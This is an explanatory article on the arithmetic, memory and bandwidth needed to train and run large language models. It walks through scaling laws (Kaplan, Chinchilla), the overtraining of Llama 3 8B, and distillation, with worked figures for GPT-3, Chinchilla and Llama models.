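# The computing power needed to train and to run large AI models, and whether advanced AI could run on modest hardware

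## How the costs of training and running a model are counted

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Companies at the front of the field need tens to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for their projects, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Producing one answer with a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. Hardware that could never have trained a model may therefore still run it, perhaps in many copies at once. The amount of hardware needed to run an advanced AI system, and whether a gaming computer could be enough, affect how many AI workers a company could put to work as soon as training ends, what a thief could do with a stolen model, and whether laws based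 on amounts of computation or numbers of chips can achieve their aims.

### Counting the arithmetic

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The dataset used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

The model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve its predictions. N is the number of parameters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by large tables of weights. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and chip makers state a chip's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

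When a model processes a token, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights performs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. For a model with 8 billion weights, this is about 16 billion FLOP, whether the token belongs to the user's question or the model's answer. Engineers call this computation a forward pass. Running a trained model is called inference and requires only forward passes.

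Training starts with the same forward pass. The model predicts the next token, the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, and then it works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one because the chip has two things to calculate at every layer. It needs to know how the error depends on the layer's weights, in order to correct them, and how the error depends on the numbers that came into the layer, in order to carry the calculation on to the layer before. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on AI models of the Earth's surface, writes out the sum for a single layer with n weights: 2n FLOP forward, 2n for the inputs, 2n for the weights, 6n in all. With D for the number of tokens in the training data, two rules of thumb follow:

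- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

A training token thus costs as much as three inference tokens. Divide the whole training run by the cost of one inference token and N drops out: for the arithmetic that went into training on a trillion tokens, the finished model could read or write three trillion. (Developers usually give larger models more data, so the gap tends to widen with size.)

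The total cost of inference can exceed that of training, because a developer trains a model once but runs it for as long as people use it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) illustrates this with the carbon emissions of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Training it emitted the equivalent of 50.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each query emits at least 368 milligrams, so about 137 million queries emit at least as much as the training run. A service that handles billions of queries a day would reach that number within hours.

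The two rules are approximations and are sometimes badly wrong. Their most important omission is attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the ones before it. The computation this takes grows with the length of the text, not with the number of weights. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of attention's computation to 2N is the length of the text divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). Meta's LLaMA 2 model with 13 billion parameters has a width of 5,120. At that width, attention adds less than 2% at 1,024 tokens, the length that Kaplan and colleagues mostly used, and 13% at 8,192 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, about the length of a book, attention takes twice as much computation as all the weights together, so 2N per token is too low by a factor of three. Developers do most of their training on short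 texts, so 6ND is more accurate than 2N.

The factor of six also doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts at a task and learns from their scores. *sGPO* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation this training needs, counts about 10N operations per token for one common method: 2N to generate the attempt, 2N to run it through a frozen reference copy of the model, and 6N to update the weights. Software overheads make the actual total higher.

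Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction because each token passes through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, the N in both rules is the number of active parameters, those that one token uses. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, needs 20 billion FLOP per token, not 200 billion. But the machine still has to hold all 100 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may go through different sub-networks. This design is the main reason a FLOP count can be so misleading about the hardware a model needs.

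### What the hardware has to supply

A machine that runs a model needs enough FLOP/s to do the arithmetic, enough memory to hold the weights, and enough memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can read from its memory. These three vary independently from one chip to another. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a unit of account, has 80 GB of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*; the newer B200 has 180 GB and reads 8 terabytes per second.

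Capacity is the easiest to work out:

- bytes for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB. Storing each weight in fewer bits, called quantisation, reduces this to 8 GB at 8 bits or 4 GB at 4 bits. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, recommends in *Transformer Math 101* (2023) adding up to 20% for other data, and reports that models can be stored at 8 bits without much loss of quality. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

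Bandwidth matters because of how a model writes. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the model produces them one at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the weights from memory all over again. It can't keep them next to its arithmetic units: an H100 has about 50 megabytes of fast storage there, against the gigabytes that the weights occupy. This sets a ceiling on speed for a single user:

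- tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For the 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, the ceiling at 16 bits is 3,350 GB/s ÷ 16 GB, or about 209 tokens per second. At 4 bits it is about 840. Quantisation speeds up a model by the same factor that it shrinks it. A mixture-of-experts model uses only its active weights to generate a token for a single user, so it can write quickly for its size.

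When a model writes a token, reading its weights from memory can take far longer than doing the arithmetic. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of LLaMA 2 13B running on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips. Together the chips can do about 1,600 trillion FLOP/s and read about 6.6 terabytes per second. They need 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token and 4 milliseconds to read the 26 GB of weights, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

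### Sharing the weights among many users

The remedy is batching, in which a chip applies each weight it reads from memory to the tokens of many users before moving on. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for the simplest case, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) on one chip with short texts. The time per token is the larger of two quantities: the bytes of weights divided by the bandwidth, or 2N times the number of users divided by the FLOP/s. Until the two are equal, adding users doesn't slow anyone down, and the cost per token falls in proportion. Beyond that point, adding users makes everyone wait longer and doesn't change the cost per token. On the TPU v5e, with 16-bit weights, the two are equal at about 240 users.

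The KV cache keeps real systems from reaching a 240-fold saving. It stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that a transformer doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. All users share the model's weights, but each conversation has its own cache, which takes up memory and which the chip has to read at each step. For LLaMA 2 13B, a conversation of 8,192 tokens needs a 6.7 GB cache, and four of these take up more memory than the model itself. The textbook's figures for the eight TPUs show how the cache affects batching. They are theoretical maxima, and the last column assumes a model with a cache one fifth the size.

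| Users at once | Memory needed | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | All users, with a smaller cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 GB | 201 | 201 | 240 |
| 8 | 80 GB | 659 | 82 | 1,429 |
| 16 | 133 GB | 788 | 49 | 2,212 |
| 64 | 455 GB | 923 | 14 | 3,757 |
| 240 | 1,634 GB | 964 | 4 | 4,529 |

The eight chips have about 137 GB between them, so with the full-size cache they run out of memory just beyond 16 users. Serving 16 users produces only four times the total output of serving one, compared with nine times with the smaller cache. Meta's later Llama models cut the cache in this way. The number of copies of a model that a given set of chips can run also depends on how long the conversations are, which can change the number several times over.

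Reading the user's prompt, which engineers call prefill, differs from writing the response, called decode, because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start. The chip can process thousands of them together in each layer, so a single read of the weights serves the whole prompt, much as it would serve a large batch of users. The speed of arithmetic therefore limits prefill. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both stages for a large mixture-of-experts system and finds that arithmetic limits prefill, and memory bandwidth limits decode, at every batch size. Bandwidth usually limits decode, but arithmetic can become the limit when texts are shorter or caches are smaller.

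FLOP/s, the number in most headlines about chips, is therefore a poor measure of how much AI a machine can run. Epoch AI has begun to rate chips for inference by their memory and the links between chips, as well as their FLOP/s. Its *AI chips* page reports that, by this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

One way operators get around the one-user speed limit is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast draft model predicts the next several tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass. This requires reading the main model's weights once instead of several times. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations generate text about three times as fast. The method works only while the hardware has spare capacity for arithmetic.

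An operator can also split a model over several chips, each of which reads its own share of the weights. The chips then have to exchange results several times per layer, and each exchange adds delay. Under Erdil's simplified formula, a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, at 16 bits, runs fastest on about 13 H100s, producing about 700 tokens per second. One H100 would produce about 130, so thirteen times the hardware gives a little over five times the speed. A fourteenth chip would slightly reduce the speed. The top speed grows roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so memory eight times as fast only about doubles it.

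### Why training needs so much more memory

A machine that holds a model comfortably may be nowhere near able to train it, and the gap is not just a matter of patience. During inference the memory contains the weights, the KV cache and little else. During training it also has to contain the gradients, which are the corrections that the backward pass has worked out for every weight, and the records of the optimiser, the procedure that applies them. The standard optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight (of recent corrections and of their squares) plus a more precise copy of the weight itself. EleutherAI's tally, in bytes per parameter, is:

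- 2 for the weights
- 2 for the gradients
- 12 for the optimiser: 4 for the precise copy, 4 for each running average

That comes to 16 bytes per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model that runs in 16 GB, or in 4 GB when quantised to 4 bits, therefore needs 128 GB to train, not counting the largest item. A single H100 has enough memory to hold nearly twenty copies of the 4-bit version, but not enough to train the model by the standard method.

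Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, often take up the most memory in training. Inference can discard them as soon as the next layer has used them, but training has to keep them for every token in a large batch until the backward pass uses them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, How To Scale Your Model gives around 40 GB for parameters, 100 GB for the optimiser and 2.5 TB for activations.

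The memory needed for training can be reduced in several ways. Torroba-Hennigen (2025), a doctoral candidate at MIT, calculates in a set of slides that keeping everything at 16 bits takes only 8 bytes per parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is still 560 GB, enough to fill seven H100s before activations are counted. An optimiser that stores its averages in 8 bits reduces EleutherAI's figure from 16 bytes per parameter to 10. Developers can also save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them during the backward pass, which takes up to one more forward pass and raises the computation per token from 6N to as much as 8N. Large training runs also spread the gradients and the optimiser's records over many chips, which helps a company with a data centre much more than somebody with one graphics card.

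### Three meanings of "can it run?"

People who ask whether a computer can run a certain model may be asking whether the model fits, whether it is fast enough, or whether it is affordable, and the answers can differ. (All of these take the model as given. Whether a future system with the same abilities could have far fewer parameters is a separate matter, and no amount of dividing bytes by bandwidth will settle it.)

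Whether a model fits on a computer depends on the computer's memory capacity. At 4 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 5 GB including overheads, which many ordinary computers have. Its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and whether that speed is adequate depends on the use. If the memory delivers 100 GB per second, the model writes at most 25 tokens per second. That is tolerable for a chat, but it is below the 35 that Epoch AI assumes users of a commercial service expect, and slow for a program that has to write a hundred thousand tokens to finish a task.

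The cost per token depends on how many users share the machine. At the rental price Erdil assumes, $2 an hour for an H100, a user with sole use of the chip at 209 tokens per second pays about $2.65 per million tokens. In 2024, by the figures Erdil cites, a commercial provider sold the output of Llama 3 8B, a model of this size, for 20 cents per million tokens, at about 400 tokens per second. Most of that thirteenfold difference comes from batching, which lets many users share the same weights. A person running a private copy on a private machine has no one to share them with, and so gets far fewer tokens from the same hardware than a company with many customers.

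## What GPT-3 and Chinchilla cost to train and to run

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) are old models, but their developers published the number of parameters and training tokens, which are the two figures needed to estimate the computing they used. Both models are dense and were trained on short texts, so the rules of 6ND for training and 2N per token for inference fit them well. Between the two models, researchers also changed their minds about how to use a training budget, which had a large effect on how much computing the finished models needed to run.

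### GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. That gives:

- training: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP
- running: 2 × 175 billion = 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

Brown and colleagues calculate that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, using a slightly more exact parameter count. They leave out attention because it usually takes less than 10% of the computation. For GPT-3, which has a width of 12,288 and was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, attention adds about 1.4% by Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

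A computer that does 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years, to train GPT-3. If arithmetic were the only limit, the same computer could run the trained model at about 2,900 tokens per second, or a 500-word page every quarter of a second. Brown and colleagues estimate that generating 100 pages takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents of electricity.

Running a model has taken as much arithmetic as training it once the model has processed three times its number of training tokens (3D), which for GPT-3 is 900 billion tokens. If each user gets through 1,000 tokens a day, including prompts, GPT-3 would reach this point in about two and a half years with a million users, or in nine days with a hundred million.

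This break-even point compares amounts of arithmetic rather than money. If chips running GPT-3 wait for memory and so do only a tenth as much arithmetic per hour as they do in training, running the model will have used as many chip-hours as training it after only 90 billion tokens.

Training also takes much more memory than running, though the gap is smaller than it is for arithmetic. At 16 bits per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 GB, which requires five H100s. Training it takes 2.8 TB, or 35 H100s, before counting activations, based on EleutherAI's figure of 16 bytes per parameter.

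### How to split a training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Since training compute is 6ND, doubling the number of parameters N means halving the number of training tokens D. Researchers judge the result by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and not quite double the data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers at the time also increased model size rather than data. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) all trained on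 270 to 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 therefore had 1.7 training tokens per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG had about 0.5.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own laws couldn't hold forever. Because data grew so slowly, the loss they predicted from compute would eventually fall below the loss they predicted from data. They expected this to happen at around 10,000 days of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used 3,640 such days, which is within that range.

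The advice changed with Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
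- They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the size of the model within each. Models that were too small or too large both did worse, and the low point between them gave the best size, which grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted a formula to all the results: loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28. This gave C^0.46.

In the formula, 1.69 is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks at a similar rate as the data grows. Putting all the extra computing into one of them therefore soon brings little improvement, and increasing both by similar factors lowers the loss with the least computing. The exponent for size is 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.45 with these rounded figures. All three methods thus recommend dividing any increase about equally between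 size and data, and the usual summary is 20 training tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their scaling law against the earlier one by Kaplan and colleagues. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the earlier law recommends 4.68 billion parameters and the newer one recommends 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller model ended with the lower loss.

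Chinchilla was the full-size test. DeepMind gave it 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

- training: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP
- running: 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token
- break-even: 3 × 1.4 trillion = 4.2 trillion tokens

DeepMind had used about the same compute to train Gopher, which has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%, and Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects. Chinchilla also needed only a quarter as much arithmetic for each token.

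The comparison is imperfect, though, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser and kept a more precise copy of its weights during training. A trial with a 680-million-parameter model showed that these changes help on their own. DeepMind also had only one pair of models to compare at this scale, and the largest of the nine fixed budgets was about a 200th of Chinchilla's. The direct comparison at 10²¹ FLOP is smaller but better controlled, and it supports the same conclusion.

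### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. Developers usually lower it during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had barely fallen when they measured the short runs.

This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the older result and then correct its method one step at a time. These are their figures for one of two datasets:

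| Method | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' settings | C^0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the model's last layer | C^0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises | C^0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit the length of each run | C^0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser for each model size, with no lowering of the learning rate | C^0.50 |

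(The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw result was 0.88, before they adjusted it for batch size.)

The corrections that mattered all concern small models. The last layer accounts for about 10% of the computation in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained but about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out distorts the trend. The original warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best training length for many small models. Those models needed extra data to get through it, which made the need for data seem to grow slowly from small models to larger ones. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also traced much of the gap to small models. They used Chinchilla's law to simulate models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had used, left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and got an exponent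 close to 0.73.

That settles the dispute in favour of equal growth, at least for dense models of this kind. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper differ by up to 15.2% from what a standard formula gives, but that the best ratio stays near 20 whichever counts one uses. But they only reanalysed the old runs, so their result can't show that 20 suits newer data. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, cite evidence that better data lowers the ratio. Extrapolating to larger models adds more uncertainty. For a model of GPT-3's size, Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods recommend 3.7, 4.3 and 12 trillion tokens, all far more than the 300 billion used to train GPT-3.

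### Running cost grows with the square root of training compute

If a developer keeps to 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, and both costs depend on N alone:

- training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²
- compute per token = 2N = √(training compute ÷ 30)

A larger model has more weights to train and is also trained on proportionally more tokens, so training compute grows with the square of the number of weights, while the compute needed to generate a token grows only in proportion to it. With 100 times the training compute, a developer can build a model ten times larger and train it on ten times as many tokens. The finished model then needs only ten times as much arithmetic for each token it generates and ten times as much memory for its weights.

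| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per token | Break-even (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 0.55 trillion |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.8 × 10¹² | 55 trillion |

The last column also rises tenfold at each step. The bigger the training run, the more tokens the same computers could produce with the finished model, and so the more copies of it they could run.

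How much the compute needed to run a model grows with the compute used to train it depends heavily on the exponent that the two studies disagreed about. If developers had kept following Kaplan and colleagues, a model trained with 100 times the compute would have needed 29 times as much compute to generate each token. With the lowest of Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, it would need about eight times as much. GPT-3 was trained under the older approach. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same training compute could have trained a 51-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens, and that model would need less than a third as much compute as GPT-3 to generate each token.

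With r tokens per parameter, compute per token is √(2C ÷ 3r), so it grows with the square root of C as long as developers keep the ratio constant. The tenfold rise is therefore the same at any ratio, not just 20.

### Where the relation fails

Long texts are one exception, because 2N leaves out attention. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention in a model of Chinchilla's width, 8,192, takes as much computation as the weights once the text reaches about 98,000 tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula counts twice as much computation for attention, which halves that length to 49,000. The computation for attention also grows more slowly with model size than the computation for the weights. If a developer increases a model's width and number of layers in proportion, N grows with the cube of the width and attention per token with the square, so a model with ten times the parameters needs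 4.6 times as much computation for attention. On very long texts, 100 times the training compute therefore multiplies the computation per token by somewhere between five and ten, though every token takes more computation to begin with.

A mixture-of-experts model must hold all its parameters in memory, but its arithmetic depends only on the active ones, so the two no longer grow in step. If OpenAI had built GPT-3 this way, with 17.5 billion of its 175 billion parameters active, training on the same text would have taken 3.15 × 10²² FLOP and running the model 3.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, each a tenth of the real figure. The model would presumably have been weaker. Its weights would still fill 350 GB, and it would still have to process 900 billion tokens before running it had taken as much computation as training it.

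Developers have been making these models sparser, meaning that a smaller share of the parameters is active. In recent large models, the total parameter count has grown faster than the active count, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). In experiments in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at each of five training budgets, and the best model had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. If a developer makes each new model sparser, the arithmetic per token could therefore rise less than tenfold when training compute rises 100-fold, while the memory needed rises more than tenfold. Sparsity has limits, however, because the best degree depends on how many parameters the developer can store as well as on the training budget.

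In practice, developers no longer keep to 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. The ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model, so a developer who expects many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B, a 2024 open-weight model (anyone may download its weights), on 15 trillion tokens, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters as Chinchilla but nearly eleven times the training data.

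| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | FLOP per token | Break-even (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 trillion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.88 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 45 trillion |

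Llama 3 70B took twenty times as much compute to train as GPT-3 but needs 60% less arithmetic per token. An estimate based only on its training compute and the Chinchilla ratio would give it 229 billion parameters, overstating its memory needs and arithmetic per token more than threefold. For OLMo-7B, which was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, the same method would give about four times the actual number of parameters.

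## Llama 3 8B, trained longer to be cheaper to run

Meta released Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, in April 2024. It trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, as many as it used for Llama 3 70B:

- training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- running: 2 × 8 billion = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20, the same compute could have trained a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would need almost ten times as much arithmetic to generate each token. At 16 bits, its weights would take up 155 GB and require two H100s, compared with 16 GB for Llama 3 8B.

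Researchers call it overtraining when a developer trains a small model on far more data than gives the lowest loss for the training compute. Meta (2024) put that optimal amount at about 200 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. It trained Llama 3 8B on 75 times as much, and the model was still improving at the end. Meta acknowledged that a larger model could have reached the same performance with less training compute, but it chose a small one because small models are much more efficient to run. Training took 1.3 million hours on H100s, or 148 years on a single chip, while one H100 is more than enough to run the trained model.

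### What Meta gave up

An older Meta model allows a rough comparison at similar training compute. Llama 2 70B (2023) has nearly nine times as many parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter, which took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The model card that Meta published with Llama 3 gives scores for both, before any training to follow instructions:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |
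|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 78.6 | 85.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 78.5 | 87.5 |
| DROP (calculating from a text) | 58.4 | 70.2 |

The smaller model scored lower on ten of the eleven tests on the card, by three points on MMLU and by nine on TriviaQA, which depends on remembering facts. Meta also improved its training data between the two models, so the larger model would presumably have been further ahead if both had been trained on the same data.

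Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with slightly less rounded exponents (0.336 and 0.283), predicts a loss of 1.96 for Llama 3 8B and 1.93 for the 77-billion-parameter alternative. It also predicts 1.96 for a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 1.56 trillion tokens. Training Llama 3 8B took about 2.6 times as much computation as training that model would, but running it takes just over a quarter as much per token. After users have put 10 trillion tokens through Llama 3 8B, the computation saved in running it equals the extra used in training.

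### Choosing a size for training and running together

A developer that knows how much people will use a model can work out the best size in advance. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fix the loss they want and look for the model that reaches it with the least total compute:

- total compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (expected inference tokens)

Many combinations of model size and training data give the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A smaller model needs more training tokens, which raises the first term, but it uses less computation for each token it processes afterwards. The equation has no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solve it numerically. They assume that the developer can forecast demand and that two models with the same loss receive the same number of requests.

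One of their examples is a model with a loss of 1.96 and an expected 5 trillion inference tokens:

| | Best for training alone | Best for training and running |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 2.81 × 10²³ | 3.22 × 10²³ |
| Inference FLOP | 3.00 × 10²³ | 1.64 × 10²³ |
| Total FLOP | 5.81 × 10²³ | 4.86 × 10²³ |

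Making the model almost half the size raises training compute by 15% and cuts inference compute by 45%, so total compute falls by 16%. Llama 3 8B, which should reach the same loss, would need 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP in total to meet the same demand of 5 trillion tokens, more than either of those two models. It is therefore too small to minimize total compute at that level of demand.

The size and training length that Meta chose for Llama 3 8B are close to the cheapest combination in dollars, as estimated by Sardana and colleagues. They assume that chips reach 50% of their top speed when they train a model or read prompts, but only 1% when they generate text, because they spend most of that time waiting for memory. An operation then costs far more in generation than in training, so it is worth training a smaller model for much longer to save on inference. To match the loss of the 30-billion-parameter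 model and handle the same 5 trillion inference tokens (17.5 billion requests averaging 285 tokens), the cheapest model has 8.58 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens. It costs $4.5 million to train and run, compared with $10.8 million for the larger model. However, the 1% figure is low for a company that serves many users in large batches, and a higher one would move the cheapest size back up towards 16 billion parameters.

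### How far longer training keeps working

These savings have a limit. By the same formula, a 5-billion-parameter model would need about 105 trillion training tokens to reach a loss of 1.96, seven times as many as Llama 3 8B used. Below about 2.9 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough, because the part of the loss that depends on model size would be too large.

The formula also comes from runs with mostly fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 to see whether it holds at higher ratios. The loss kept falling as the ratio rose, with no sign of a plateau, and scores on a broad collection of tests improved. But only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the largest, with 6 billion, stopped at 20. No model near the size of Llama 3 8B was trained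 at close to its ratio.

More data also helped less than the formula predicts. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to their shorter runs, it overestimated the benefit of very long ones, and each batch of longer runs they added made the fitted curve flatter. With the coefficients from all 47 models, the predicted gap in loss between Llama 3 8B and the 77-billion-parameter alternative is about 0.12 rather than 0.03. These coefficients come from small models and different data, and even they don't fit the longest runs well. Still, they suggest that Meta gave up more quality than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies, which is consistent with the scores against Llama 2 70B.

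Overtraining may also make a model harder to shrink further. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and quantised them afterwards. The damage grew with the number of training tokens per parameter, and grew exponentially as they reduced the number of bits. Their explanation is that a model with more information packed into each weight loses more when its weights are rounded. At 3 bits, some of the models trained longest performed worse than models trained on less data. If this holds for larger models, someone running a model at 4 bits on a home computer gets less benefit from overtraining than the 16-bit scores suggest.

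The cause is disputed, however. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that in open models the damage from quantization jumps when the developer lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, regardless of how much data the model has seen. If so, Kumar and colleagues mostly measured the effect of their learning-rate settings. They fitted their law to models with 30 to 220 million parameters and checked it only up to 1.7 billion, so it can't reliably predict how much quality an 8-billion-parameter model loses. The quality of a 4-bit model has to be measured by testing that particular model, although its memory needs are easy to calculate.

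*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) gives a similar warning about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more for a particular use. Longer initial training made some models better before fine-tuning but worse after it, because fine-tuning made them forget more.

### Distillation

Developers can also improve a small model (the student) by training it on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), a method called distillation.

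In ordinary training, the model learns at each position only from the token that actually came next. A teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 95% to "Canberra", 3% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". The training program adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. The student gets much more information from each token this way, including which wrong answers are nearly right.

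In a simpler method, the teacher model generates answers to many questions, and the developer discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest, as on any other text. Because it needs only the teacher's text, this method works even if the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid service. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibits using the model's output to improve other companies' language models.

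Distillation uses a lot of compute too, because the teacher has to process or write every token the student learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, included a 405-billion-parameter model. If that model had supplied probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens used to train an 8-billion-parameter student, it would have used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times as much as the student's own training. Developers can avoid most of this extra compute by using the teacher only for a smaller, later stage of training.

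Meta used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to improve the smaller ones after their main training, according to its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 8-billion-parameter version correctly answered 72.6% of a set of programming problems, compared with 62.2% for the version from April, and 84.5% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 79.6%. Meta made other changes in the three months between the two versions, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from using the larger model. The larger model still scored well above the 8-billion-parameter one, with 89.0% on the programming problems and 96.8% on the maths problems.

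### Exchange rates between training and inference

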